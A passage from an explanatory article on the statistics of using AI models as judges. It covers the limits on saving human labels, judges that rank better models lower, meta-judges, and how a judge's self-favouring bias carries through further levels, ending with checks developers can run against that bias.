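The saving is often smaller. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge passes 95% of its right answers and fails 45% of its wrong ones. The judge is correct 90% of the time, but ρ² is only about 0.18, so an evaluator who needed 1,000 human labels would still need about 820. In tests on two benchmarks with pass-or-fail verdicts, the possible saving exceeded half only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

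High agreement with people also doesn't guarantee a small bias. A judge that agrees with the human verdict 95% of the time can still overrate one model by 5 points and underrate another by 5, which could reverse a true gap of almost 10 points.

A judge can even rank better models lower. Suppose its answers to 100 yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and it is right on 80 of them. A model that gets those 80 right, plus ten of the other 20, will match the judge on 90, because it makes the same mistakes as the judge on the remaining ten. A perfect model will match the judge on only 80 and so rank lower.

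The limit on savings holds for any right-or-wrong score, so it also covers a meta-judge that approves or rejects a judge's verdicts. If the meta-judge is no more accurate than the judge, it can at best halve the number of human labels needed to measure the judge's accuracy. Dorner and colleagues note that the limit doesn't apply where checking is much easier than judging. A checker that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could save up to three quarters of the labels.

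### What a further level needs

In the toy model, outside labels reduce the bias in proportion to their share of the training. Suppose a share a of the judge's training cases have labels from a source with bonus h, and the meta-judge handles the rest. The judge's bonus then settles at

(1 − a)m + ah.

If people who don't favour the judge label a quarter of the cases, h is zero, and a meta-judge with a bonus of 2 leaves the judge with a bonus of 1.5. If a model related to the meta-judge provides the labels, h may be close to m, in which case the labels barely reduce the judge's bonus. The formula also applies only if the judge treats all cases alike. If all the labelled cases are mathematics problems, the judge may become fair about mathematics but stay partial about essays.

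A further level removes bias when its own bonuses are smaller than the judge's, for every author and not just for the judge. Developers can't observe those bonuses directly, but they can make small ones more likely and test for them:

- **Give the checker something the judge lacks**, such as a known answer, an expert's notes, or two versions of the same content.
- **Measure shared mistakes on cases with known answers**, especially those where the judge backs its own wrong answer. A different company name is not enough.
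- **Train on answers from several authors.** If one model wrote everything, favouritism looks the same as general leniency.
- **Test for new favourites.** The judge may now overrate the meta-judge, the source of its labels, or their relatives.
- **Take the final gold labels from an independent source**, which rules out the meta-judge and any model that learned from it.

Mathematical proofs graded by experts can meet most of these conditions, but a chatbot's judge usually can't if its meta-judge was trained on the same chatbot's answers and a third model from the same family supplies the gold labels.
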